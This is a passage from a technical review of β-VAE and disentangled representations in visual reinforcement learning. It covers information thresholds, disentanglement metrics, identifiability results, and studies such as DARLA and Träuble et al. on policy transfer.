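The ManiSkill results suggest that a background that stays still throughout an episode is easier than one that moves. Still backgrounds can also hurt performance, though. In the DMC-VB benchmark, static distractors alone reduced the plain autoencoder's return on the walker by more than 40%. That encoder was small and frozen, whereas DreamerV3 had more capacity and also learned from the reward.

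The other difference is that DMC-VB tested policies on distractors they had not seen in training, while ManiSkill used the same 88 scenes for training and testing. A model that has memorised all 88 photographs can recognise each one and separate it from the robot. It may do worse in a new room, which Freed and colleagues did not test. The Distracting Control Suite results are worse because the four test videos were new. An agent trained on only four videos could memorise them and learn nothing that helps with four others. The returns on new videos don't show whether DreamerV3 failed to learn the tasks or learned them and failed to transfer.

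Even agents that do not reconstruct have shown conflicting results on transfer to new backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues trained the 2020 bisimulation agent with drifting circles, and it still performed well on natural video, but Freed and colleagues report that later tests found it did poorly on unfamiliar distractors. VIBES scored 930 on the reacher task with new videos, so a policy can transfer between videos when the latent representation leaves out most of the video.

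## What does raising β do to the information a VAE keeps?

The KL term is the only part of a VAE's loss that discourages the encoder from storing the film behind the walker. Raising β gives this term more weight, which makes the encoder store less without requiring labels or reward. But the reconstruction error still determines what the encoder discards first, and if the nuisance varies more than the task-relevant factor, that is the task-relevant factor.

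### Information and mismatch

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use a known identity to split the KL term into two parts. Let q(z) be the distribution of latents over the whole dataset: pick an image at random, encode it and draw a latent. For any image,

ln [ q(z | x) / p(z) ] = ln [ q(z | x) / q(z) ] + ln [ q(z) / p(z) ]

because q(z) cancels. Averaging over images and latents gives

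average KL = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The mutual information I(x; z) is the amount of information, in nats, that a latent carries about which image it came from. The term KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) measures the mismatch between the prior and the distribution of latents pooled across all images, and it is zero when the two are the same.

The standard Gaussian prior has independent coordinates, so reducing the mismatch pushes the latent's coordinates towards independence, which is how the KL term can encourage disentanglement. Reducing the mutual information only makes the latent less informative. A larger β penalises both more heavily because it multiplies their sum. Kim and Mnih conclude that disentanglement should be best at some β above 1, and that beyond this value the latent holds too little information to recover the factors.

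### The threshold for keeping a direction

If the encoder and decoder are linear, we can calculate what a given β removes. Let λ be the variance of the images along one principal component, and let σ² be the variance of the decoder's pixel noise. Suppose the encoder spends R nats on this direction. For Gaussian data, R nats can reduce the unexplained variance from λ to λe^(−2R) at best, so the direction adds

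λe^(−2R) / 2σ² + βR

to the loss. The first small amount of information lowers the reconstruction error at a rate of λ/σ² per nat and costs β per nat. If λ is below βσ², even that first amount isn't worth its price, and the best R is zero. If λ is larger, the encoder gains by adding information until the unexplained variance has fallen to βσ². Solving for R gives

R = ½ ln( λ / βσ² )

Wang and Ziyin (2022) prove in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* that the best linear VAE follows this threshold. In posterior collapse, latent coordinates match the prior for every image and so carry no information. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the solution for σ² = 1, which leads to the same number of nats. The threshold for β = 1 comes from *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019).

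Wang and Ziyin compare raising β with using a narrower latent. Both remove the weakest directions, but raising β also blurs the remaining ones, which a narrower latent leaves untouched.

For Gaussian data, the mismatch is already zero in the best linear VAE at β = 1, and it stays zero as β rises. A larger β therefore cannot make the coordinates more independent in this setting and only removes information.

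### The background outlasts the target

In the 64 × 64 example, the background has a variance of 40 and the small target has a variance of 4. The table shows what a linear VAE with at least two latent units keeps at σ² = 1. The hit rate is for an agent that receives the sampled latent, including its noise, and has to press the button matching the target.

| β | Nats for the background | Nats for the target | Unexplained variance (of 44) | Best possible hit rate |
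|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 2 | 96% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.35 | 4 | 84% |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0 | 8 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0 | 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0 | 24 | 50% |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 50% |

(The target is on or off, not Gaussian, so part of its 0.69 nats is mismatch and not information.)

Raising β shrinks this latent, but more and more of what remains is about the nuisance background. The background's share of the KL rises from 73% at β = 1 to 81% at β = 2 and 100% from β = 4. At β = 5 the latent contains nothing about the target but still explains 80% of the pixel variance. The background disappears only at β = 40, when the latent is empty.

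If the agent receives the encoder's mean instead of a noisy sample, information about the target disappears more abruptly as β rises. The mean differs between "on" and "off" at any β below 4, so a policy could in principle read the target perfectly, but at β = 4 the difference vanishes.

No choice of β in this example keeps the target and drops the background. The background's threshold is ten times the target's because its variance is ten times as large, and changing σ² multiplies both thresholds by the same factor. With σ² = 0.01, they are 400 and 4,000 instead of 4 and 40, so β = 250, which Higgins and colleagues used on celebrity photographs, would keep both factors. Lucas and colleagues point out that for any β there is a pixel noise, with a matching learning rate, that produces identical training updates. A β from one paper therefore means little in another unless both use the same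 pixel noise and scale the reconstruction loss the same way.

Raising β can help the agent when the task-relevant factor has more variance than the nuisance. If their variances are 40 and 4, any β between 4 and 40 keeps the task-relevant factor and removes the nuisance. Faint sensor noise behind a large robot might meet this condition, but a film that fills the wall behind a small target does not. Wang and Ziyin note that losing some directions can be desirable because it can help denoise the data.

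### Deep networks lose factors in a similar order

Lucas and colleagues tested whether pixel noise has the predicted effect in deep VAEs. They trained networks with 200 latent units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and counted a unit as collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. With the noise variance fixed at 10, 90% of the units collapsed and the average KL was 29 nats. At a variance of 1, which many public implementations use, 27% collapsed and the average KL was 125 nats. At 0.1, 3% collapsed and the average KL was 369 nats. On photographs of faces, the KL also rose steadily as the noise fell, but the share of collapsed units changed less regularly.

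Wang and Ziyin varied β itself, using nonlinear networks with five latent units on the same digits. As β rose, the units switched off one after another, at roughly the values the linear theory predicted. The generated digits became blurrier and less varied, and at about β = 5 the model produced the same image every time.

Burgess and colleagues tested which factors a model keeps when the information it can use is limited. They used dSprites, a set of small white shapes on a black background that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. They gave a decoder the true factors through noisy channels, and the noise level of each channel was learned. During training, they raised the total information allowed from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model used all of it for horizontal and vertical position. The reconstructions had the right size by 7.3 nats, the right shape by 15.4 and the right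 rotation by 23.8. They explain that an error of a few pixels in position ruins the pixel match, so information about position improves the reconstruction most.

In NoisyShape, position was random and the agent controlled the shape. A β-VAE trained on those images would probably lose shape well before position as β rose, which would be the wrong order for this task. DreamerV3 also kept position and lost shape there, although its KL term measures something different from a β-VAE's.

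### Disentanglement scores rise and then fall

A strong KL penalty can organise a latent better. Burgess and colleagues trained two models on images of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. At β = 1, the VAE spread position over four latent coordinates, and small steps in the latent sometimes made the dot jump. At β = 150, the model used two coordinates, one for each direction, and the dot moved smoothly.

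As β increases further, disentanglement scores typically peak and then drop. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) attributes the drop to lost information. Two common scores, MIG and SAP, measure the gap between how well the best and second-best latent coordinates predict each factor. When no coordinate predicts anything, the gap is zero, so a latent that carries no information about the factors gets the same score as a badly entangled one.

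They also prove that if the decoder of a linear VAE learns its own pixel noise, with a separate level for every direction, any β above 1 leads to a latent with no information. The threshold suggests that this happens because a VAE leaves a variance of βσ² unexplained in each direction it keeps, so the decoder raises its estimate of the noise from σ² to βσ². This raises the threshold by another factor of β, and the process repeats until every direction has fallen below it. In simulations with 100 observed variables, 5 factors and 10 latent units, the disentanglement scores collapsed towards zero above β = 1.

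This result is consistent with the table, which holds the pixel noise fixed. If the decoder instead learns a single noise level for all directions, the outcome depends on the data. Wang and Ziyin show that complete collapse is then impossible when β is below 1, but can occur on some datasets when β is 1 or higher.

Vu and colleagues propose adding a second penalty on squared error. On three image benchmarks, this kept the disentanglement scores stable over a much wider range of β. In the linear model with fixed noise, the extra penalty has the same effect on the encoder as a smaller σ². It lowers the threshold for every direction, so it helps the encoder keep the background as much as the target.

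### Controlling the amount of information

Other remedies set the amount of information directly instead of choosing β and accepting whatever KL results. Burgess and colleagues replaced the β-weighted penalty with

γ · | KL − C |

where γ is a large constant and C is a target in nats that rises slowly during training. The encoder first has room only for the factor that improves the reconstruction most, and it takes on further factors as C grows. The intention is that each new factor will settle in a coordinate of its own without disturbing the earlier ones. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* describes this as forcing the network to specialise on one factor at a time. In *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018), a study of exploring agents, a model trained with a weight of 150 and a capacity that rose to 12 nats usually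 put the positions of two balls in separate coordinates.

*ControlVAE* (Shao, Yao and colleagues, 2020) adjusts β during training to reach a target KL. A feedback controller lowers β when the KL falls below the target, so that the encoder can store more, and raises β when the KL goes above it.

*DynamicVAE* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2020) changes β and the target KL during training. β starts large, so that factors emerge one by one, then falls below 1 as the target KL gradually rises. On dSprites, with a final target of 20 nats, its reconstruction error was comparable to that of an ordinary VAE. It scored 0.48 on a variant of MIG, against 0.16 for a β-VAE with β = 4 and 0.05 for the ordinary VAE. This is good evidence that disentanglement doesn't require discarding so much information, though the scores for individual factors were uneven: about 0.72 for each position coordinate, 0.65 for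 size, 0.20 for shape and 0.10 for rotation.

Kim and Mnih's own remedy, FactorVAE, leaves the KL weight at 1 and adds a penalty on total correlation, a measure of dependence between the latent coordinates. To estimate it, they train a classifier to distinguish real latents from fakes made by shuffling each coordinate separately across a batch of images. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the coordinates are independent. FactorVAE disentangled better than a β-VAE with the same reconstruction error. However, the penalty can shrink to zero and leave poor disentanglement. *ControlVAE* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the earlier paper, uses the same feedback controller to hold the penalty at a small positive value.

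All of these methods can preserve a small target by letting the latent hold more information, but none indicates which factor matters. In the 64 × 64 example, fixing the total KL selects a row of the table or a point between two rows. The first 1.15 nats all go to the background, and the two factors share the rest equally, so the target always gets less than the background. FactorVAE doesn't remove the background either, because the background and target are independent and a latent that encodes them in separate coordinates incurs no penalty.

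The problem is what the information has to achieve, not the limit on its amount. Burgess and colleagues relate the β-VAE to the information bottleneck, an older method that maximises

I(z; y) − β · I(x; z)

where y is the answer to some task. If y is the state of the target, information about the background earns nothing and costs β per nat, so the best latent drops it at any positive β. In a β-VAE the image itself takes the place of y, and information about the background then earns more than anything else.

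### Images alone cannot identify the factors

Raising β is also not guaranteed to separate the factors and put the film in coordinates of its own. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that nobody can guarantee this from images alone.

The argument is easiest to follow with two factors, b and t, that are independent standard Gaussians. Define

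u = (b + t) / √2 and v = (b − t) / √2

These are also independent standard Gaussians. Suppose one process draws b and t and renders an image from them, while another draws u and v, computes b and t from them, and renders the image in the same way. Both processes produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies. A latent with one coordinate for b and another for t is disentangled under the first process but completely entangled under the second, since changing u alone changes both coordinates. A method that receives only images cannot determine which process produced them.

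Rotating the factors in this way works only for Gaussians, but Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many suitable remixings exist for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. More images do not help distinguish the original factors from the remixed ones.

The theorem covers arbitrary datasets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for structure in real data that might favour the right solution. A method can therefore succeed if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

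VAEs acquired such an assumption by accident. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that the VAE objective, in its general form, does not change if one rotates the latent space and adjusts the networks to match. But engineers usually give the encoder independent noise for each coordinate, mainly for convenience, and this makes the objective depend on the rotation. The decoder's errors are smallest when separate coordinates change the image in directions at right angles to each other. Lucas and colleagues prove that a linear VAE, unlike a plain linear autoencoder, gives each principal component its own coordinate when the components have different variances.

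Using a VAE thus amounts to assuming that the factors of a scene correspond to perpendicular directions of different variance. This holds in the 64 × 64 example because the background and the target occupy different pixels and have different variances. It is less plausible for a walker whose hip and knee move the same pixels.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how reliably these assumptions work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven datasets, six regularisation strengths per method and 50 random seeds. The seed and regularisation strength mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset.

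In one result, as a higher β strengthened regularisation, the coordinates of the sampled latents became less correlated, as the theory intends. But the coordinates of the encoder's means, which researchers usually use as the representation, generally became more correlated.

### What pairs of images add

A small amount of supervision avoids the impossibility result. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen et al., 2019) analyses when disentanglement is guaranteed by partial information such as labels for some factors, pairs of images that share a factor, or pairs ranked by a factor.

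In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) need only pairs of images in which some factors have changed and others have not, with no labels to show which. They prove that unlimited such pairs identify the factors, up to their order and the scale of each coordinate, if the number of changed factors is known and every factor is sometimes the only one that two pairs have in common. In the two-world example above, a pair in which only t has changed would show a change in both u and v, so the pairs reveal that b and t are the factors that vary separately.

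Their algorithm is a small change to the β-VAE. It encodes both images and measures how much the two encodings differ in each coordinate. It treats coordinates with small differences as unchanged and averages their two encodings, then reconstructs both images. The cut-off is halfway between the largest and smallest difference, so nobody has to specify how many factors changed. In a study of over 15,000 models on five datasets, this reliably produced disentangled latents without using the true factors to select the models.

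Successive video frames are a natural source of such pairs, and the paper's example is a robot arm filmed at two moments. But the method needs some factors to stay the same within each pair. When a film plays behind a running walker, every joint and much of the background change from one frame to the next, so neighbouring frames may not meet this condition.

Pairs also contain no information about reward. In the robot example, the two factors that change between the images are an arm joint and the background colour. The method learns a coordinate for each and treats them alike.

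### Separating is not discarding

As researchers usually define it, a disentangled latent keeps nuisance factors. In the 2020 paper on pairs, the latent must contain all the information about every factor, each in its own coordinate or group of coordinates. In 2018, Locatello and colleagues described the ideal as a compact latent that holds everything in the image and does not depend on the task. A latent that dropped the film would not meet this standard.

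A latent can also discard one factor without separating the others. For example, two latent variables that each mix the walker's hip and knee angles are entangled, even if they contain no information about the film.

Separating the film from the posture does make the film easier to discard. If the film has its own coordinate, a policy can ignore it by setting one weight to zero, and an engineer who knows which coordinate it is can delete it. The policy has to learn to subtract one from the other if every coordinate mixes the two. But even with separate coordinates, identifying the one that doesn't matter still requires a person or a signal such as the reward.

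A β-VAE can also lose a task-relevant factor and still get a perfect score on some disentanglement metrics. Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE on dSprites that used only three latent units, for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and ignored rotation. It scored 100% on the metric proposed by Higgins and colleagues, with shape left out of the test. In that metric, a classifier has to identify which factor was held fixed across a set of images. It can identify a single missing factor by elimination, because none of the others is fixed. Kim and Mnih designed a stricter metric that prevents this.

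## Does a higher β or a more disentangled latent help the policy?

Studies from 2017 to 2021 that trained policies on VAE latents with different values of β reached conflicting conclusions. In one, a more disentangled latent helped the policy transfer to altered scenes. In another, raising β made training worse. The largest study found no benefit from disentanglement itself. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the experiments, such as whether the encoder kept learning alongside the policy and what changed between training and testing.

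### DARLA: one policy, new scenes

*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal et al., 2017) tested whether a policy trained on a disentangled latent still works when the scene changes. In its motivating example, an agent learns to pick up oranges and avoid apples in a world where oranges are always in blue rooms and apples in red ones. If the agent learns its visual representation from reward alone, it has no reason to separate the fruit from the room, and its policy may fail when the fruits change rooms. If the fruit and the room have separate coordinates, the policy can use the fruit's and ignore the room's.

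Their agent, DARLA, learns in three stages:

1. It collects images without any reward and trains a β-VAE on them.
2. It freezes the encoder and learns a policy from the latents by reinforcement learning.
3. It runs the policy in changed scenes with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

One test used DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game. The agent had 60 seconds to collect objects worth +1 or −1 in a room with green or pink walls.

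| Objects | Green room | Pink room |
|---|---|---|
| Cans (+1) and hats (−1) | Policy training | Test only |
| Balloons (+1) and cakes (−1) | Policy training | Policy training |

The encoder's training images showed every object in both rooms, so the test combination was new only to the policy.

In the other test, a Jaco robot arm had to reach for an object. Higgins and colleagues trained the policy in simulation, then tested it on a real arm and in simulation with new object colours and camera positions.

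Across tasks and learning algorithms, DARLA's median score in the changed scenes was 2.7 times that of agents without a pretrained encoder. (The paper also calls this a 270% improvement, which would mean 3.7 times.) DARLA also did significantly better than versions with an entangled β-VAE or a denoising autoencoder trained on the same images, so the extra images alone do not explain the gain. In the original DeepMind Lab scenes, however, DARLA scored roughly 20% lower than agents whose encoders could learn from reward.

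### What β did in DARLA

In DeepMind Lab, the β needed to separate the room from the objects made the objects vanish from the reconstructions. This is what the threshold in the last section predicts for small objects. The agent earned its rewards from those objects, so Higgins and colleagues changed the reconstruction loss. They first trained a denoising autoencoder to fill in blanked-out rectangles of the image. They then froze it and trained the β-VAE to minimise

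‖ J(x̂) − J(x) ‖² + β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

where x̂ is the β-VAE's reconstruction and J(x) is the output of one of the denoising autoencoder's later layers. The idea is that features learned by filling in missing patches reflect objects better than raw pixels do. With this loss, a β of 1 gave a disentangled latent and 0.1 an entangled one. The arm experiments kept the ordinary pixel loss and compared β = 175 with β = 1.

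The DeepMind Lab result therefore does not support raising β in a VAE that reconstructs pixels. The arm result does, but in that experiment β changed both how much information the latent held and how that information was arranged. The disentangled encoder used only 8 of its 32 latent coordinates, while the entangled one used all 32. Some of the gain in transfer may come from discarding detail rather than from disentanglement.

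Higgins and colleagues also trained agents with a range of β values in DeepMind Lab and compared their transfer with a disentanglement score. The correlation was 0.6, so the score accounted for about 36% of the variance in transfer. To compute the score, they trained a linear classifier to identify the room and the object from the latent, using only some room–object combinations, and measured its accuracy on the others. Its correlation with the policy's transfer is unsurprising because the score also tests transfer to new combinations.

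The agents in this comparison used Episodic Control, an algorithm that estimates an action's value by averaging the returns of similar situations in its memory. It finds these situations by their distance in the latent space, so a change in the wall colour can mislead it directly. This sensitivity can't fully explain the result, because the overall gain also covered DQN and A3C, which train neural networks on the latent.

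### A larger test that controls for information

*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) trained many more encoders and compared ones that held similar amounts of information. In its simulation, a robot finger with three joints reaches for a cube or pushes it to a goal. Seven factors vary in the images: the three joint angles, and the cube's two position coordinates, orientation and colour.

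They trained 240 VAEs with ten latent coordinates each. Half were β-VAEs, and half were the variant from the last section that learns from pairs of images. Within each half, they combined β values of 1, 2 and 4 with two schedules for introducing the KL penalty, images with and without added noise, and ten random seeds. They then froze every encoder and trained 11,520 policies. The policies received the joint angles and velocities directly, so they needed the encoder only for information about the cube.

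Träuble and colleagues trained the encoders on cubes of eight colours and the policies on four of these. They then tested the policies on the other four colours, which were new only to the policies, and on colours new to both. They also replaced the cube with a sphere and ran some of the policies on a real robot.

Almost all the policies learned their task. When the colours were new to the policy but not to the encoder, disentanglement was weakly linked to success at reaching. At the end of training, three standard disentanglement scores had rank correlations with reward of 0.12 to 0.24. When the colours were new to the encoder too, there was no link.

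A disentangled latent also tends to be more informative, which could explain even the weak link. To check, Träuble and colleagues measured informativeness by training small networks to predict the seven factors from each latent. For each encoder, they estimated the expected reward from the five encoders with the most similar prediction accuracy, then subtracted this estimate from the actual reward. The correlations between this difference and the disentanglement scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.10. Policies on disentangled latents had also learned faster early in training, but the adjustment removed this advantage.

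This is good evidence that disentanglement doesn't improve transfer once the factors are equally easy to predict. Disentanglement could still help by making the factors easier to predict, in which case adjusting for prediction accuracy removes a real benefit along with the confounder. But an engineer who can measure prediction accuracy could select encoders on that and ignore the disentanglement score.

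### Why a neural network may not care about separate coordinates

The first layer of a policy network multiplies the latent by a weight matrix, so it can undo any rotation of the latent. A network trained with plain gradient descent from random Gaussian weights does equally well on average with a latent or a rotated copy, so a latent that gives each factor its own coordinate is no easier to use than one that mixes the factors by rotation. Real encoders can also mix factors in other ways, which may be harder to undo.

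Träuble and colleagues suspected that their networks had no built-in tendency to use separate coordinates, so they repeated all the policy training with an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer. Reading a factor from its own coordinate takes a single weight of 1. If a 45-degree rotation has spread the factor over two coordinates, reading it takes two weights of 0.71, so the penalty is 41% higher.

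The penalty generally improved transfer, though it lowered reward in the training scenes, especially for pushing. Policies with disentangled latents did not benefit from it more than the others.

### Input noise and a cheap prediction test

Two other things did predict transfer to scenes that were new to the encoder. Adding noise to the encoder's training images improved transfer in simulation and on the real robot. The best predictor was a test that needs no reinforcement learning. Träuble and colleagues trained small networks to predict the factors from the latent on images with some cube colours, then measured the networks' error on every factor except colour, using images with other cube colours.

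When the new colours were also new to the encoder, this test had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.89 with the reward for reaching, depending on whether the policies had the L1 penalty. It needs only a few labelled images and about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach.

Träuble and colleagues also used the test to choose 50 policies for the real robot, all of them policies whose encoders scored well on real images. Without further training, about 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube.

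This test closely resembles the disentanglement score in DARLA. Both train a simple predictor on part of the data and check whether it still works when a factor changes. In both studies, a latent that passed such a test also tended to support a policy that transferred, so the two agree more than their conclusions suggest.

### When an algorithm picks out individual coordinates

Separate coordinates matter more when an algorithm uses them one at a time. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* describes an agent that had no reward and aimed to produce as many different outcomes as possible. It controlled a simulated arm that could grasp and move one ball, while a second ball drifted at random whatever the arm did.

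The agent first trained a VAE on images of the scene and grouped the VAE's ten latent coordinates into five pairs. It then repeatedly chose a pair, set a target value for it and found the past attempt whose outcome was closest to that target. It tried a variation of that attempt and stored the new outcome. In 90% of its choices it favoured the pairs on which it was improving fastest, and in the rest it chose at random.

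With the β-VAE, one pair of coordinates held the position of the graspable ball and another held that of the drifting ball. The agent improved only on the first pair and concentrated its attempts there. Over 20 trials of 10,000 attempts, it moved the ball to as many different places as an agent that received the true positions of both balls. Its record of improvement could also be used to identify, without any labels, which coordinates it could control.

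With an ordinary VAE, every pair of latent coordinates mixed the positions of the two balls. If a coordinate mixes both positions equally, half of its variance comes from a ball the arm cannot move, so even a perfect throw usually misses the target value. The agent's estimates of its own improvement fluctuated at random, and splitting the latent into pairs did worse than treating it as a single block. When the drifting ball barely moved, the pairs gave no advantage.

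*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Disentanglement-based Reachability Planning* (2023) reports a similar benefit for an agent that plans towards goals in latent space. Distances between a VAE's latents did not grow steadily with the distance between object positions. Disentangled latents followed the positions of the object and the robot more closely, and planning improved.

*Representation Matters* (2020) compares the two uses on tasks where a robot lifts, stacks and pushes blocks. Disentanglement gave better auxiliary tasks, which are extra goals made from the latent for the agent to practise, but it had only limited benefits when the latent was the policy's input. This matches the difference between the goal-space agent, which picks out individual coordinates of the latent, and the policies of Träuble and colleagues, which can combine all of them.

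### When the encoder and policy train together

DARLA and the study by Träuble and colleagues froze the encoder before training the policy. Yarats and colleagues trained both at once and found that training was unstable, but lowering β improved both stability and return. They got their best results with a deterministic autoencoder, which has no latent noise.

The formulas from the last section help to explain why β matters here. In a linear VAE, a latent coordinate that encodes a direction with variance λ has noise of variance

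βσ² / λ

when its total variance is 1. The noise variance is therefore proportional to β. For the small target in the 64 × 64 example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.50 at β = 1 and 0.71 at β = 2.

This noise affects both the critic's input and its training target, which is the reward plus the critic's own value estimate for the next latent. Errors in one estimate therefore carry over into the target for another. The encoder also changes during training, so the meaning of the critic's inputs shifts.

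Yarats and colleagues found that the policy's gradients also made joint training unstable, independently of β. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the two networks shared the encoder's convolutional layers. When the policy's loss changed these layers, it also changed the critic's ratings, on which that loss depends. Blocking the policy's gradients from reaching the encoder improved results considerably, while the critic's gradients still supplied information about the task.

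Their autoencoder replaces the KL term with very small penalties on the size of the latent (coefficient 10⁻⁶) and on the decoder's weights (10⁻⁷). This keeps some of the regularising effect of a VAE without the noise.

Yarats and colleagues also tried replacing the image decoder with one that predicts the simulator's true state, which is about as clean a target as a designer could supply. This helped less than expected, and on ball in cup it did worse than having no decoder. They suspect that the handful of numbers in the state gives too little error signal to train a large image encoder.

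These experiments show that latent noise can disrupt joint training. None of them changed the scene's appearance between training and testing, so they do not test DARLA's claim about transfer.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years appears to have varied β in an image VAE and measured the effect on a policy in new scenes. The most similar recent work, *Disentangled World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds a β-VAE penalty to a world model. It first pretrains a video predictor on recordings with changing colours, using a loss that includes the usual KL term towards a learned prediction and a second KL term towards a standard Gaussian, as in a β-VAE. It then trains a DreamerV2-style agent with the same two terms and a further loss that keeps the agent's latents close to those of the pretrained model.

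Wang and colleagues switched the scene to a different set of colours halfway through the agent's training. Their agent did better than DreamerV2 and several other agents on five control-suite tasks and a robot-arm task of pushing an object. It differed from the other agents in its pretraining, extra loss and KL term all at once, so the comparison cannot show how much disentanglement contributed. Removing the loss that ties the agent to the pretrained model did lower performance when they moved from walker videos to the cheetah task.

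Other recent studies vary the weight of a KL term in networks that do not reconstruct images. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) trains an encoder with a contrastive loss to identify which variant of the environment the agent is in. A small KL weight at the start of training sped up learning, and a larger one at the end gave the best final return. Compression can help in this setting because the loss rewards information about the environment's variant, not pixels. These results come from three training runs per setting.

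In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a robot policy learns a narrow latent with a KL penalty from recorded data before reinforcement learning begins. Raising the KL weight from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ increased the latent's noise from about 0.002 to 0.16, but the learning curves during reinforcement learning were almost the same. Even the highest noise was well below what the linear calculation gives for the small target.

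*The Latent That Never Was* (2026) re-examines Action Chunking Transformers, a popular robot imitation method that trains a VAE on action sequences. Even at a KL weight of 0.001, the latent held at most about 0.002 nats. Policies succeeded about as often when random noise replaced the encoder's output during training, or when training used neither. By contrast, DARLA's arm encoder kept eight working coordinates at a weight of 175. The difference is probably partly because Action Chunking Transformers average the reconstruction loss over many values instead of summing it, which makes the KL term relatively heavier.

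### What could reconcile the studies

| Study | Encoder during policy training | β values | What was new at test time | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues (DARLA) | Frozen | 0.1 and 1 with the feature loss; 1 and 175 with the pixel loss | Room–object combinations, colours, camera positions, a real arm | Higher β transferred better |
| *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* | Frozen | 1 and 150 | Nothing; the agent set its own goals | Separate coordinates helped exploration |
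| Yarats and colleagues | Learning with the policy | Several, and an autoencoder with no noise | Nothing | Lower β was better |
| Träuble and colleagues | Frozen | 1, 2 and 4 | Colours, shape, a real robot | No benefit beyond informativeness |

A frozen encoder gives the policy inputs whose meaning stays the same, so latent noise does less damage. In the DARLA experiments, when Higgins and colleagues let the encoder keep learning from reward, the A3C agent transferred significantly worse on every task than with a frozen encoder. They attributed this to overfitting to the original scenes. The DQN agent still transferred very well, and they could not explain why. Freezing is therefore safer for transfer but not always necessary.

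Disentanglement should help most when familiar factors appear in new combinations, because each coordinate keeps its usual meaning. The DeepMind Lab experiments tested this case, and so did Träuble and colleagues with the four colours that were new only to the policy. This was the only setting in which Träuble and colleagues found even a weak link to disentanglement. Values the encoder has never seen are a different problem, because the β-VAE's objective does not determine how the encoder will respond to them.

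The arm experiment in DARLA seems to contradict this, since its object colours were also new to the encoder. But Higgins and colleagues drew the training colours from the whole range of red, green and blue, leaving out only small regions around ten test colours. Those regions cover at most about 4% of the range, so every test colour had close neighbours in the training data. Träuble and colleagues' encoders had seen only eight colours. The camera positions in the arm test, however, overlapped little with the training positions.

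Raising β removes small objects from the latent first, and the policies in these studies needed the objects. In the goal-space study, the two balls' difference in size helped, because the β-VAE encoded the larger ball's position first and the smaller ball's later, in different coordinates. Two balls of the same size might not have separated so neatly, and a much smaller ball might have vanished.

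**Coverage of the pretraining data.** Images alone do not identify the true factors, so the successful studies chose their images carefully. Higgins and colleagues showed the encoder each object in each room. They made the arm reach towards invisible objects in random positions, so that its pose did not reveal where the visible object was. They also had to stop their image-collecting agent from walking into walls, because close-ups of walls otherwise dominated the data. The goal-space study placed both balls independently and uniformly. Träuble and colleagues used data in which some factors were correlated, which can make them harder to separate.

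The evidence doesn't show which of these differences matters most, because no study varied them one at a time.

### Choosing β in practice

If the encoder and policy train together, the evidence favours a very small β or a deterministic autoencoder. Blocking the policy's gradients from the encoder is worth trying before adjusting β.

If the encoder is frozen, a sensible starting point is the lowest β that gives a usable latent, followed by a check that the latent still encodes the task's objects. Inspecting reconstructions is quick, but probing the latent for the object's position is a better check. In Träuble and colleagues' study, accuracy at predicting the cube's pose accounted for most of the link between informativeness and reward. Without labels, reconstruction error is a rougher guide. It correlated with reward in their experiments as long as the images resembled the encoder's training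 data, but the control-suite results with video backgrounds show that it can mislead when most of the error comes from a nuisance.

Values of β rarely carry over between papers, so the KL in nats, overall and per coordinate, is easier to compare. *L-VAE* (2025) learns the weights of both loss terms during training instead of setting β by hand, but its tests cover disentanglement benchmarks.

Raising β makes most sense when an algorithm will use single coordinates as goals or auxiliary tasks, and when the factors vary independently in the pretraining images. Increasing the latent's capacity gradually, as the goal-space study did, reduces the risk of losing a small object. If the latent still omits objects, changing the reconstruction target, as in DARLA, addresses the cause more directly than tuning β.

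For transfer to new scenes, the results of Träuble and colleagues suggest training several encoders on noisy images and choosing the one that predicts the factors most accurately on a small labelled set from the new conditions, rather than aiming for a higher β or a more disentangled latent.

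## Which other objectives separate the task-relevant factors, and what do they lose?

Images alone don't show which parts of a scene affect the reward, so any method that separates the task-relevant factors needs another source of information. That source can be a person, the agent's own actions, the reward, or what is predictable about the future. Each source misses some task-relevant factors, and a latent built on it tends to lose them.

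### Masks and descriptions from a person

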